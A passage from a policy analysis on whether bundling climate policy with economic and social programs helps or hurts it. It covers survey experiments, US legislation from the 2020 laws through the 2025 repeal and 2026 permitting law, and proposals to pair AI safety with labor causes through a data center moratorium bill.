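In May 2020, the same three researchers tested the reverse kind of bundle, which added climate spending to an economic package. They surveyed just over 1,000 people about relief for the coronavirus recession and described the results in Equitable Growth's *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages*. In the conjoint experiment, investment in wind and solar power raised support for a relief package by 8.5 points, and clean transportation raised it by 6.1. New electricity transmission made no difference. Yet when asked directly, 58 percent of the same people said that Congress should focus on relief alone.

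The researchers suggested that people feared climate programs would come at the expense of aid. Someone could also prefer the greener of two relief packages and still wish that Congress would deal with climate and relief separately. A conjoint experiment can detect only the preference between packages.

In *Examining public support for comprehensive policy packages to tackle unhealthy food environments*, people judged packages of measures such as a sugary drinks tax and nutrition standards for schools. On average, 65.4 percent supported the packages. But when people could give up a package in favor of single measures from it, they did so in 46.6 percent of the tasks. About a third of them preferred single measures nearly every time. They became less resistant when they could design a package themselves, which suggests that many objected to particular combinations rather than to combining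 measures at all.

Tying an economic policy to green work can also reduce opposition among people who dislike the policy. Data for Progress found that among Trump voters, opponents of a job guarantee outnumbered supporters by 15 points. When the guaranteed jobs were in work such as expanding renewable energy, the margin was 1 point. The difference may have little to do with climate, since a promise of useful work on power plants could sound less like welfare than a promise of any job at all.

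### One climate policy, with or without a partner

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, used a simpler design, closer to an ordinary poll. They surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberal and half conservative, between August 26 and September 7, 2021. Everyone rated four climate policies: a carbon tax with monthly checks for taxpayers, federal funding for energy research, a tax incentive for renewable energy and efficiency, and a requirement for 80 percent carbon-free electricity by 2030.

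One group saw these policies alone. The other four groups saw each climate policy together with one addition:

- **Economic redistribution:** higher taxes on households making over $400,000, monthly cash payments to citizens, a public health insurance option, or fewer obstacles to unions along with unionized clean energy jobs
- **Infrastructure:** better roads, bridges and rail
- **Social justice:** a commission to monitor how policies affect marginalized communities, a similar commission for women and racial minorities, or a quarter of new infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or racial minorities
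- **A regulatory pause:** no new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)

The descriptions didn't mention a party or the package's cost. Marshall and colleagues scored strong opposition as 0, slight opposition as 0.333, slight support as 0.667 and strong support as 1, then averaged each person's four answers. They had predicted that the additions would raise support by attracting people who liked them.

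| What people rated | Change in average support | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy alone | | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | -0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With social justice | -0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With a pause in EPA rules | -0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Adding redistribution or infrastructure made no detectable difference to overall support. Adding social justice or the EPA pause lowered support for all four climate policies by more than chance would easily explain.

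The gaps between liberals and conservatives are less certain because they exclude people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative, about half of the sample. Each average in those columns therefore comes from between 99 and 134 people. Only the narrowing under the EPA pause is statistically significant (p = 0.004). The widening under social justice has a p-value of 0.08, so if the additions had no real effect on the gap, a change this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

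The EPA pause shows that an addition can narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives without increasing support. It was the addition most likely to appeal to conservatives, and a bill introduced in 2019 had combined a similar pause with a carbon tax and dividends. In the experiment, it halved the gap, but only because liberals turned against the package. Conservatives' support barely changed, and "somewhat conservative" people became less supportive, by 0.07. A sponsor who offered this concession would have lost existing supporters and gained almost no new ones.

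The social justice items reduced support mainly near the center. Support fell by 0.09 among the somewhat conservative and by about 0.05 among the somewhat liberal, although the second drop could be due to chance. If these two groups were the same size, they would account for about 0.035 of the total loss of 0.05. Support among firm liberals stayed about the same, so no gain on the left offset the loss in the middle.

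Marshall and colleagues think negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to what one dislikes in a package than to what one likes, may be part of the explanation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because conservatives gave the redistribution packages the same average rating as climate policy alone. Matt Burgess, one of the researchers, gave another reason in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations*. He described the average American as "economically liberal and socially conservative," which would mean more people support redistribution than either of the two additions that failed. The survey did not ask what people thought of each addition by itself, so it does not show how much each reason contributes.

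### Why the two results differ

The two studies overlap on only two subjects, unionized clean energy jobs and health insurance. Marshall and colleagues did not test a job guarantee, retraining, affordable housing or a minimum wage. Bergquist's list had no equity commission and no contracts reserved for businesses owned by women or minorities. The "social" policies that raised support by 11 points in one study are therefore different from the "social justice" policies that lowered it in the other, and a person could want cheaper housing without wanting an equity commission.

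Even on health insurance, the two studies tested different policies. Bergquist and colleagues described universal insurance run by the government, and adding it reduced support among Republicans. Marshall and colleagues described a public option, which people could choose whether to join, and counted it as redistribution. They averaged its effect with those of three other policies, so their result of 0.00 could come from a popular tax on the rich and an unpopular cash payment cancelling out.

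The tasks also differed. In the conjoint design, people chose the package they liked better, even if they would vote against both. Comparing packages also draws attention to the parts that differ. In the survey by Marshall and colleagues, each person saw and rated only one version of each policy. Someone who already favored a carbon-free electricity rule might give it the same rating with or without union jobs, yet choose the version with union jobs if offered both.

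The surveys were also two years apart. By late summer 2021 Biden was president and Congress was working on large spending bills, so people may have been quicker to recognize equity programs or cash payments as part of a Democratic agenda. Neither study can show whether this mattered.

For all these reasons, comparing 12 points with 0.05 does not show that the gains are larger than the losses. The two figures are also in different units. On the scale that Marshall and colleagues used, one step is a third of a point, so an average loss of 0.05 could mean that 15 percent of people moved down by one step. The share of people in favor would not change if they all moved from strong to slight support, but it would fall by 15 points if they all moved from slight support to slight opposition.

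The estimated effect for redistribution was zero, with a standard error of 0.02, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from -0.04 to +0.04. By the same arithmetic, an effect of +0.04 would mean that 12 percent of people had changed sides, the same as Bergquist's average gain, if everyone who moved went from slight opposition to slight support. Marshall and colleagues also analyzed the answers as simple support or opposition and got similar results, which makes a gain that large unlikely, but a smaller one could easily have gone undetected. They say that this type of bundle deserves more study.

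Neither study found that economic additions drove away Republicans or conservatives when people read a short, neutral description. This is encouraging for the job guarantee in 4(H) and the union jobs in 4(G), which critics of the resolution expected to repel the right. The results are worse for universal health care and for programs defined by race or sex. Action on monopolies, in 4(N), is not in the list on Bergquist's slide or among the additions that Marshall and colleagues tested, so neither result applies to antitrust.

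### How a package can gain support and widen the gap

The effect of an added policy on total support is the sum of each group's change in support, weighted by the group's share of voters. The partisan gap changes by the difference between the change among Democrats and the change among Republicans, regardless of the size of each group. An added policy can therefore raise total support and widen the partisan gap at the same time.

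In this invented example, a sponsor adds a job guarantee to a climate plan:

| Group | Share of voters | Support for the climate plan alone | Support with a job guarantee | Change | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 75% | 90% | +15 | +6.75 |
| Independents | 15% | 55% | 60% | +5 | +0.75 |
| Republicans | 40% | 40% | 30% | -10 | -4.0 |
| All voters | 100% | 58% | 61.5% | +3.5 | +3.5 |

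The job guarantee raises total support by 3.5 points but also widens the partisan gap from 35 to 60 points, so an advocate can truthfully say that it made the plan more popular, and a critic that it made the plan more partisan. With these gains among Democrats and independents, Republican support could drop by almost 19 points before total support began to fall.

The result also depends on each state's mix of parties. In a state with 30 percent Democrats, 10 percent independents and 60 percent Republicans, the same changes lower total support by 1 point, so a senator from that state has reason to oppose an addition that polls well nationally.

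The gap between Republicans and other people probably widened in this way in Bergquist's results. Suppose Republicans made up 40 percent of the sample and adding an economic policy did not change their support. For the average to rise by 12 points, support among everyone else must have risen by 20, so the gap would have grown by 20 points even without any backlash. If Republicans also became somewhat more supportive, the gap grew less.

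A party with enough votes to pass a law alone can accept a wider gap between the parties in return for more enthusiasm on its own side, but a sponsor who needs votes from both parties cannot, and should look at the change among Republicans before the total. Marshall and colleagues tested two additions with some appeal beyond the left, infrastructure and the EPA pause, and neither brought in a detectable number of conservatives. Their results suggest that a sponsor is unlikely to win over the right by adding something it likes.

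### Packages in Britain and Europe

Researchers in Europe have mostly studied narrower packages that pair a costly climate measure with compensation for the people who would pay for it. Several experiments suggest that compensation can make ambitious measures more acceptable across ideological groups. These results are better evidence for the resolution's compensating items, such as help with heating bills, than for items like free college that don't repay people for the costs of climate policy.

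A British study, first released as *Climate change mitigation and workers' interests* (2025) and later published in revised form by Ardron, Stark and colleagues (2026), tested a package closer to the American resolution. In January 2024, the researchers asked about 2,200 adults to rate a Green New Deal that would convert Britain to clean electricity through publicly owned energy services. It would also end new oil and gas licenses, create jobs in renewable energy, guarantee jobs in the public energy companies, and make producers pay for their waste. The average rating was 70.44 on a scale from 0 to 100, and support was high among voters of all parties.

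The researchers also asked ten people who had rated the plan at 20 or lower to write the best case for it. They turned these texts into four short arguments, about gains for everyone, gains for poorer people at the expense of the rich, energy security, and wildlife. Reading one of these arguments raised support further and had a marked effect on the plan's opponents. This was a good way to find arguments that skeptics might accept, and the American resolution hardly used one of them, energy security.

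But the study cannot show that the job guarantee or public ownership helped, because everyone rated them together with the clean electricity plan. Participants also read about the good effects the evidence suggested, but no case against the plan. The job guarantee was narrower than the American one, covering jobs in public energy companies rather than a job for anyone who wanted one. In any case, ratings like these did not persuade British politicians. In 2021 the Labour Party promised £28 billion a year for green investment, but it then cut the commitment repeatedly, which Ardron and colleagues attribute to economic restraint and worries about public opinion.

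The American and British studies all measured approval rather than voting. *Employment, green industrial policy investments and public opinion*, a US experiment registered for January and February 2026, was designed to measure how people intended to vote for president and the House, as well as how strongly they supported investment in renewable energy and low-carbon manufacturing.

### What a campaign would add

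In all of these experiments, people gave their opinion within minutes of reading about a package, rather than after months of hearing opponents attack it. McConnell, who found that the name "Green New Deal" lowered support in the rural West, argues that experiments on bundling can only partly explain how people will receive a real policy, because much depends on whether the package becomes associated with one party.

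Public support for a job guarantee may withstand some criticism. The Nation's *What Running on a Jobs Guarantee Could Mean for Democrats* reported on a survey in which it was the only economic proposal that people in every party viewed positively, and support rose slightly even when they read Republican arguments against it. But the survey did not attach the guarantee to a climate plan, and most Republicans did not support the green jobs guarantee that Benegal and Green presented as a Democratic policy.

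Opponents also choose which part of a package to talk about. A conjoint experiment gives every item one line of neutral text, but an opponent in a campaign can ignore the housing and retraining programs and spend the whole advertising budget attacking free college. A package with nine popular items and one unpopular item may therefore do well in a survey but badly in an election.

Average support also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Ardron and colleagues cite research on why small groups often defeat reforms that most people favor: people who would each lose a lot organize against the reform, while people who would each gain a little don't organize for it. Surveys also don't measure the organizing that the coalition argument relies on, such as union members knocking on doors for a package that includes the jobs their union wants.

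Opponents would attack a narrow climate plan too, so the case for bundling depends on whether attacks would hurt a broad plan more. In the example above, the broad plan started 3.5 points ahead, with 61.5 percent support against 58. If a hostile campaign reduced support for the narrow plan by 10 points and for the broad plan by 15, the narrow plan would lead by 48 percent to 46.5, and neither would have a majority. None of these experiments measured how much more, if at all, attacks hurt a broad plan than a narrow one.

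## What happened in elections and in Congress

Elections and votes in Congress since 2019 partly support each side. Democrats who endorsed the resolution did slightly better than expected in 2020, and a package that joined climate policy to health care became the largest climate law in US history. Republicans repealed much of its climate program within three years.

### The House elections of 2020

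*Electoral appeal of climate policies* (Carmack, Dolšak and Prakash, 2022) compared House Democrats seeking reelection in November 2020 who had endorsed the resolution before the election with those who had not. In a regression that held other measured factors constant, endorsers' vote share was 2.01 percentage points higher than non-endorsers'.

The regression controlled for each member's 2018 vote share and the Democratic presidential vote in the district. It also controlled for race, education, unemployment, poverty, COVID-19 deaths, the number of fossil fuel workers, exposure to natural disasters, and spending by both candidates. Two other signs of a member's environmental views, a Sierra Club endorsement and a score from the League of Conservation Voters, had no detectable link to vote share. Carmack and colleagues suggest that voters noticed the resolution because it was so controversial.

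But members chose whether to endorse, and those in liberal districts risked the least by doing so. Controlling for the presidential vote accounts for some of this difference, but not for a member's skill as a campaigner or a weak local Republican Party. Democrats also won many swing seats in 2018, an unusually good year for them, and few centrists endorsed the resolution. If the swing-seat Democrats lost ground in 2020 for other reasons, the regression could overstate the benefit of endorsing.

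Many endorsers also held safe seats, where a rise in vote share from 75 to 77 percent doesn't change who wins. The effect in seats near 50 percent matters to the party, and an average across all districts is weak evidence of that effect.

Another problem is that the study compares Democrats only with each other. Republicans attacked Democrats, including Biden, over the Green New Deal whether or not they had endorsed it. Suppose a moderate lost two points because of these attacks and an endorser in a safe seat lost none. The study would find the same two-point advantage for endorsers, even though the resolution had only harmed the party.

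Democrats lost about a dozen House seats that year and argued over why. In E&E News' *Green New Deal takes center stage as Dems point fingers*, Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, a relative moderate on climate, said he did not believe that colleagues' support for the plan had caused moderates to lose their seats.

Carmack and colleagues state that they did not test for cause, and they leave open whether voters were rewarding the climate items or the social ones. Their newspaper version, *For Democrats, trying to slow climate change is good politics* (2022), was less cautious, with a subtitle suggesting that cosponsorship had "helped." The result is reasonable evidence that incumbents who chose to endorse the resolution were not ruined by it, but weak evidence that a Democrat in a swing seat would have gained by joining them.

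The issue of climate change may have helped Democrats in 2020 even if the resolution did not. According to UC Santa Barbara, a team that included Burgess and Marshall, who also worked on the bundling experiment, estimated that voters' opinions on climate change caused a swing of at least 3 percent in the popular vote away from Republicans.

### Laws that passed with Republican votes

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so a party with fewer seats has to win votes from the other party. Congress passed climate legislation with support from both parties in December 2020, 21 months after the Senate vote on the Green New Deal.

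One measure, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, required an 85 percent cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Chemical companies that made the replacements wanted it. Tom Carper and John Barrasso, who had clashed over Carper's climate resolution in March 2019, settled its terms with the Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana. The other measure, the Energy Act of 2020, authorized research and demonstration projects in nuclear power, energy storage, carbon capture and other technologies and, like the first, contained no social program.

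Congressional leaders put both climate measures into a law of more than 5,000 pages that also funded the government and paid for pandemic relief. The Senate approved it by 92 votes to 6. This was also bundling, but it joined climate policy to items that almost no senator was willing to block. Trump signed the law while still attacking the Green New Deal, so the attacks had not prevented all climate legislation.

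The infrastructure law of 2021 was much larger, with about $550 billion in new spending, mostly on transport, water and broadband. Progressive Democrats delayed the House vote for weeks to keep the bill tied to a second one containing the party's social program. When leaders held the vote anyway, six Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez, voted no. The bill passed by 228 to 206 and would have failed without the votes of 13 Republicans.

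### How reconciliation rewards a one-party package

The second bill instead used a process called budget reconciliation. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts, and the committees then write a bill. Senate rules limit debate on that bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot hold it up indefinitely and it needs only a simple majority to pass, with the vice president breaking a tie.

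A united majority party can therefore add items that the other party hates without losing votes it needs. Congress also gets few chances to use the procedure, often one or two a year, so members with unrelated priorities all try to put them in the same bill. So lawmakers may bundle policies without having any theory about public opinion.

The procedure also limits what a package can contain. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision that has no effect on the budget, or only one incidental to its purpose, and it then takes 60 votes to keep it. Tax credits pass this test easily. A plain requirement for clean electricity, a new right to organize or a stricter antitrust law would probably fail. In February 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, judged that a $15 minimum wage failed. The resolution's items on unions in 4(I) and monopolies in 4(N)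 were therefore poorly suited to the one route that did not require Republican votes.

### From Build Back Better to the Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats began in the summer of 2021 with a budget plan for about $3.5 trillion, which they called Build Back Better. To pass it, they needed the votes of all 50 of their senators. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, first used his vote to block a $150 billion program that would have paid utilities that added clean electricity quickly and charged those that did not. The party dropped the program that October.

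The House passed a smaller version in November, 220 to 213. On December 19 Manchin said he could not vote for it, citing inflation and the national debt. In July 2022 he and Chuck Schumer agreed on a much narrower bill, the Inflation Reduction Act. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House 220 to 207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

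Every item below was in the version that the House passed in 2021.

| Item | In the 2022 law? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy tax credits | Yes | Partly repealed |
| Larger credits for companies that pay prevailing wages | Yes | Still attached to the surviving credits |
| Medicare negotiation of drug prices | Yes | In force |
| Larger health insurance subsidies | Yes, through 2025 | Expired |
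| Extra $4,500 for buyers of union-made electric cars | No | |
| Civilian Climate Corps, a jobs program for conservation work | No | |
| Preschool and child care | No | |
| Paid family leave | No | |
| Larger child tax credit | No | |
| Major investment in affordable housing | No | |

The items that survived had to be acceptable to the most reluctant Democrat. Drug price negotiation also saved the government money. Those savings, along with a minimum tax on large corporations, helped pay for about $369 billion in energy and climate spending. None of the advocates' four arguments for bundling was that one item could pay for another.

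The coalition argument did fairly well inside the Democratic Party. Ocasio-Cortez, who had opposed the infrastructure law, voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, although it had lost most of its social program and required the government to keep offering oil and gas leases. But the wider package had helped stall the climate program for about eight months. Democrats passed the climate subsidies after removing most of the items unrelated to climate and one of the strongest direct climate measures.

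### What Congress repealed in 2025

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2024, and they also used reconciliation to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The vote was 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes the law's main effects on energy subsidies.

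| Subsidy | Change | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 | $189.7 billion |
| New clean power plants | Wind and solar had to start construction before July 5, 2026, or must produce power before 2028; other sources have until 2033 to start construction | $152.2 billion |
| Home solar panels and efficiency upgrades | Ended after 2025 | $98.6 billion |
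| Manufacturing of clean energy parts | Earlier end for wind parts, and a new credit for coal used in steelmaking | $48.8 billion |
| Hydrogen | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | $5.9 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with about 40 percent more for reused carbon | Costs $10.9 billion more |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 | Costs $25.7 billion more |

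The estimates for power plants, manufacturing, nuclear plants and carbon capture run through fiscal year 2033, and the others through 2034.

Accounts differ on how much of Biden's climate law survived. Bittle (2026), in *Biden's climate law is dead. The energy transition might not be*, wrote that Congress had repealed almost all the main subsidies. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, found that most of the tax credits were still in place, although Congress had rescinded most of the grants and loans. Both can be right, since the credits that ended early were among the largest.

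Bermel also modeled the power sector from 2025 to 2035 under the old and new policies. In the model, the new policies kept 74 percent of the growth in clean power capacity and 67 percent of the emissions cuts projected under the old ones. Because it covers only electricity, the model leaves out the loss of the vehicle credits, and Bermel warns that permit freezes and stop-work orders are holding actual construction below the modeled level. C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) cited a projection that US emissions across the whole economy would be 7 percent higher in 2035 than if the original credits had stayed.

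The pattern of cuts is some evidence against the argument that visible benefits protect a climate law. The research group EESI found that Congress had eliminated the incentives that went directly to consumers while leaving some business credits fairly intact. A car rebate is a highly visible benefit, but few people received one. The Congressional Research Service reports that 487,990 buyers of new electric vehicles claimed an average of $6,709 each in 2023. Stokes and Mildenberger had wanted much broader programs, so the repeal only partly tests their argument.

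Union support did not save the credits either. *What Survived?* (2025), by the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, accused Republicans of sabotaging progress on "good, union jobs in the clean economy."

### Why Republicans repealed the credits

One-party passage is the simplest explanation, since no Republican had a past vote for the Inflation Reduction Act to defend, but two cases count against it. The Affordable Care Act also passed without Republican votes, in 2010, and it survived in 2017 because three Republican senators voted against repealing it. Wind and solar power had bipartisan support, which did not protect them. Congress created the wind credit in 1992 and extended it many times with votes from both parties, and Trump signed an extension of the wind and solar credits in December 2020.

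Republicans were looking for cuts to offset part of the cost of their tax reductions, but cost doesn't explain which cuts they made. They kept the credit for existing nuclear plants, although ending it would have saved about $25 billion according to a 2023 estimate, and they spent more on carbon capture and clean fuels.

Fossil fuel interests explain those choices better. Oil producers can use captured carbon to force more oil out of the ground, and the new coal credit directly benefits coal producers. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University linked the changes to the administration's stated aim of expanding fossil fuel production. But nuclear and geothermal power compete with gas, and both kept their credits years longer than wind and solar did. The technologies that fared best were mostly those Republicans already liked, so party identity may have mattered as much as lobbying.

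The effect of the Green New Deal label is the hardest to isolate. When Trump signed the law, he said it would end the "Green New Scam," but the credits it kept came from the same 2022 law as the ones it cut. A senator could evidently attack the label while defending the subsidies. Joni Ernst, who had brought the $93 trillion poster to the Senate floor in 2019, worked with two other Republicans in 2025 to win a longer deadline for wind and solar projects. Her state, Iowa, gets more than half its electricity from wind.

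According to Bittle, about two dozen Republicans in Congress had said they wanted to preserve clean energy incentives, and almost all of them voted for the repeal. The label could have made that vote easier, but the 2025 law was also a bundle, so a Republican who wanted to save the credits would have had to vote against tax cuts, border security money and most of the president's program. A bill that only repealed the credits would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats.

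Republican control and the need for money therefore best explain why Congress cut the subsidies, and the interests and loyalties of Republican members help explain which ones it cut. Reconciliation let Democrats pass the law, and Republicans later cut the subsidies, without any votes from the other party. The label may have added to the pressure, but the pattern of repeal can be explained without it.

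### From climate to electricity bills

By the 2025 elections, Democrats had begun to talk more about energy prices. Mikie Sherrill was elected governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and two Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission in a campaign about power bills.

The shift went further in 2026. Heatmap News' *The Battleground Districts Where Electricity Bills Have Surged the Most* (2026) found that September electricity bills in competitive Republican-held districts had risen by a median of 21 percent in two years. Harder's *Democrats' blue wave leaves climate behind* (2026) reported that Democrats barely mentioned climate change and campaigned overwhelmingly on affordability, including electricity bills and the fuel prices that rose during the war with Iran. Markey, running for reelection, played down the Green New Deal. In Texas, James Talarico won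 a Senate seat after promising to protect oil and gas jobs while expanding renewable energy.

Critics on the left called this "climate hushing." Featherstone (2026), in *Climate Change Is on the Ballot*, accepted the charge as fair but also saw candidates finding subtle ways to connect the environment with household costs. They were still joining energy policy to economics, but their aim was cheap power, and lower emissions were a side effect. This approach has a weakness, because the same argument counts against any climate policy that raises prices. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who had championed the state's climate program, pushed in 2026 to weaken parts of its climate law because of costs.

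Democrats won both chambers of Congress that November. Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress* reports that most of the Republicans targeted by a solar industry campaign group lost their seats. These wins should not be credited to the new message. Harder notes that Democrats from every wing of the party did well, and the war and high prices would have hurt the president's party in any case.

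### The permitting law of 2026

A month after the election, Congress passed another energy law with votes from both parties. Democratic leaders had promised Manchin a separate bill to speed up permits for energy projects when he agreed to the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, but that bill failed the same year. Four senators, two from each party, negotiated a new version in 2026. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, with 14 Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Senate Passes Measure to Speed Up Energy Projects* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Williams (2026) noted in *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* that the 46 Democrats who voted for it had defied their leaders. Trump signed the bill two days after the House vote, according to the White House's *Congressional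 Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

The law sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Renewable energy companies wanted a different provision, which makes it harder for an administration to revoke permits it has issued. The law also expands federal authority over interstate power lines and requires data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026).

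This was also a broad package, but its sponsors chose items to attract both parties. Oil and gas companies, renewable developers and the AFL-CIO all lobbied for it. Environmental groups, the NAACP and many tribal groups opposed it, and Representative Jared Huffman of California called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. As in the experiment by Marshall and colleagues, weaker environmental rules reduced support on the left, but enough Democrats still voted for the bill for it to become law.

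The permitting law's effect on emissions is uncertain, because it speeds up pipelines as well as wind farms. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, one of the four negotiators, wanted more renewable projects, which Trump has been reluctant to support. Bermel had argued in July that permits and power lines were the real limit on clean energy, and that easing those constraints would achieve more than restoring the wind and solar credits.

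### A larger law or a longer-lasting one

Advocates of bundling can point out that no narrow bill came close to the Inflation Reduction Act in size. Ten Republican senators would not have voted for $369 billion in climate spending, whatever the bill was called, and drug price savings helped pay for it. The factories and solar farms built with the subsidies remain after the repeal, and in Bermel's model, so do two thirds of the expected emissions cuts in the power sector.

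Critics can reply that investors plan for decades and the law's main subsidies lasted less than three years. The narrow refrigerant measure of 2020 attracted far less attention, but the 2025 law left it in place. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2021 that the measure would prevent the equivalent of 4.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2050, or about 160 million tons a year on average. That is about a third of the 470 million tons a year that the 2025 repeal will add by 2035, according to the projection that C2ES cited.

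That comparison favors narrow laws only where they are an option. Refrigerant makers had a substitute to sell and wanted the rule, whereas coal and oil companies had much more to lose from a law that replaced their products. The choice in 2022 was probably between a one-party law and no large climate law. The one-party law did not need to include a broad social program, though, and Manchin's refusal suggests that it could not have passed with one.

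Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some want to restore the credits. Reconciliation would let them pass a bill without Republican votes in the Senate, but overriding Trump's veto would take two thirds of both chambers. ABC News' *Democrats plan to push clean energy to lower bills* (2026) pointed out that any major change will therefore need Republican votes.

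## Proposals to join AI safety to labor, equity or antitrust causes

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on unsafe AI, job losses, electricity bills and union jobs. The bill is the closest parallel in AI policy to the Green New Deal and has some of the same sponsors. Many AI safety advocates would prefer a much narrower program that Republicans could also support. Some populists on the right also connect the dangers of AI to jobs, children and distrust of large technology companies, and they have no real counterpart in the climate debate.

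### AI as a fight about power

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the fullest case for a broad program in its 2025 road map. The institute calls AI "a fight about power, not progress" and argues that the industry has an incentive to act against working people. It advises campaigners to show how AI companies harm ordinary people, help workers organize, and demand "zero-trust" rules that don't depend on companies' promises. It also wants experts in different fields to work together, and a plan for public-minded innovation that isn't centered on AI.

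The institute chose examples that affect people directly, such as companies using personal data to set individual prices and wages, and Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency using AI in its cuts to federal agencies. Data centers are the most promising case for a wide coalition, because they raise energy costs and affect rural voters particularly badly. Free-market and progressive groups had both criticized tax breaks for data centers. In Indiana, the Citizens Action Coalition called for a moratorium in October 2024, 17 months before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill.

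AI Now's proposals do not join those causes to AI safety. The institute thinks people don't see the industry as a threat to workers partly because the best-known warnings concern technical bias or existential risk, which it calls "disconnected from people's material realities". By contrast, Green and Healy wanted to add social policy to the Green New Deal but did not doubt that emissions mattered. A safety group that joined AI Now's coalition would have allies who regard its main concern as a distraction.

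Unions have their own reasons to want AI rules. The AFL-CIO started a "workers first" campaign on AI in October 2025, calling for collective bargaining over new technology, limits on workplace surveillance, and worker training. The Teamsters have campaigned for laws that require a human operator in driverless trucks. These demands concern how employers use AI, and a company could meet all of them while training a model that nobody can control.

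### The data center moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with ten findings about what AI might do. Six mainly concern lost jobs, and the act also lists the net worth of five billionaires. Another finding is the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

The moratorium would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, along with other large data centers that have the power supply or cooling for AI chips. Companies could not build new sites or upgrade old ones until Congress had passed laws to ensure all of the following:

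- The federal government approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public gets a share of AI companies' wealth.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities around them can reject them.

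Requiring approval before release is a safety measure, although one review would have to cover both privacy and extinction risks. The union jobs do not affect how a model behaves. The job protections resemble the Green New Deal's compensation measures, because they would go to people AI harms.

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. The United States would have no such laws when the act took effect. Few if any other countries would have them either, so the ban would at first apply to nearly every foreign buyer.

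Unlike the 2019 resolution, this bill would be binding, and it uses bundling as a bargaining tool as well as a way to attract votes. A company that wanted to build a data center would have to accept the whole program. But if Congress could agree only on requiring approval for models before release, it would have to amend the act before construction could restart. Meanwhile, companies could keep training more dangerous models in their existing data centers.

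Sanders has argued for AI safety as well as jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had posted a video of experts discussing how AI could lead to human extinction. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), he objected to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" deciding humanity's future, while Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. She introduced the House version of the act on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

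Support has since spread beyond the party's left. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called for a moratorium at a Washington event on November 17. Will Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement who had just won a House seat in Michigan, did the same. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, an online petition for the bill, lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as another supporter of a national moratorium.

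The coalition argument for bundling assumes that new allies will fight for the original cause as well as their own, but some have left AI safety out. The petition's model letter to Congress covers water, energy bills, climate change and local communities, but not extinction or loss of control. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine likewise spoke about prices, the power grid and pollution at the November event.

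McGovern appealed to people "from across the political spectrum," and Cohen (2026) argued in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that opposing data centers could unite red and blue communities. But every member of Congress Times Republican named at the event was a Democrat. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump, who wants more data centers, could veto it.

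### Advocates who want to keep safety separate

The policy writer Anton Leicht anticipated this choice in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025, soon after OpenAI released its first AI agents. He expected jobs to crowd out other AI issues because people notice layoffs, vote on them, and hear about them from politicians who already have policies to offer. He described three options for safety advocates without choosing one.

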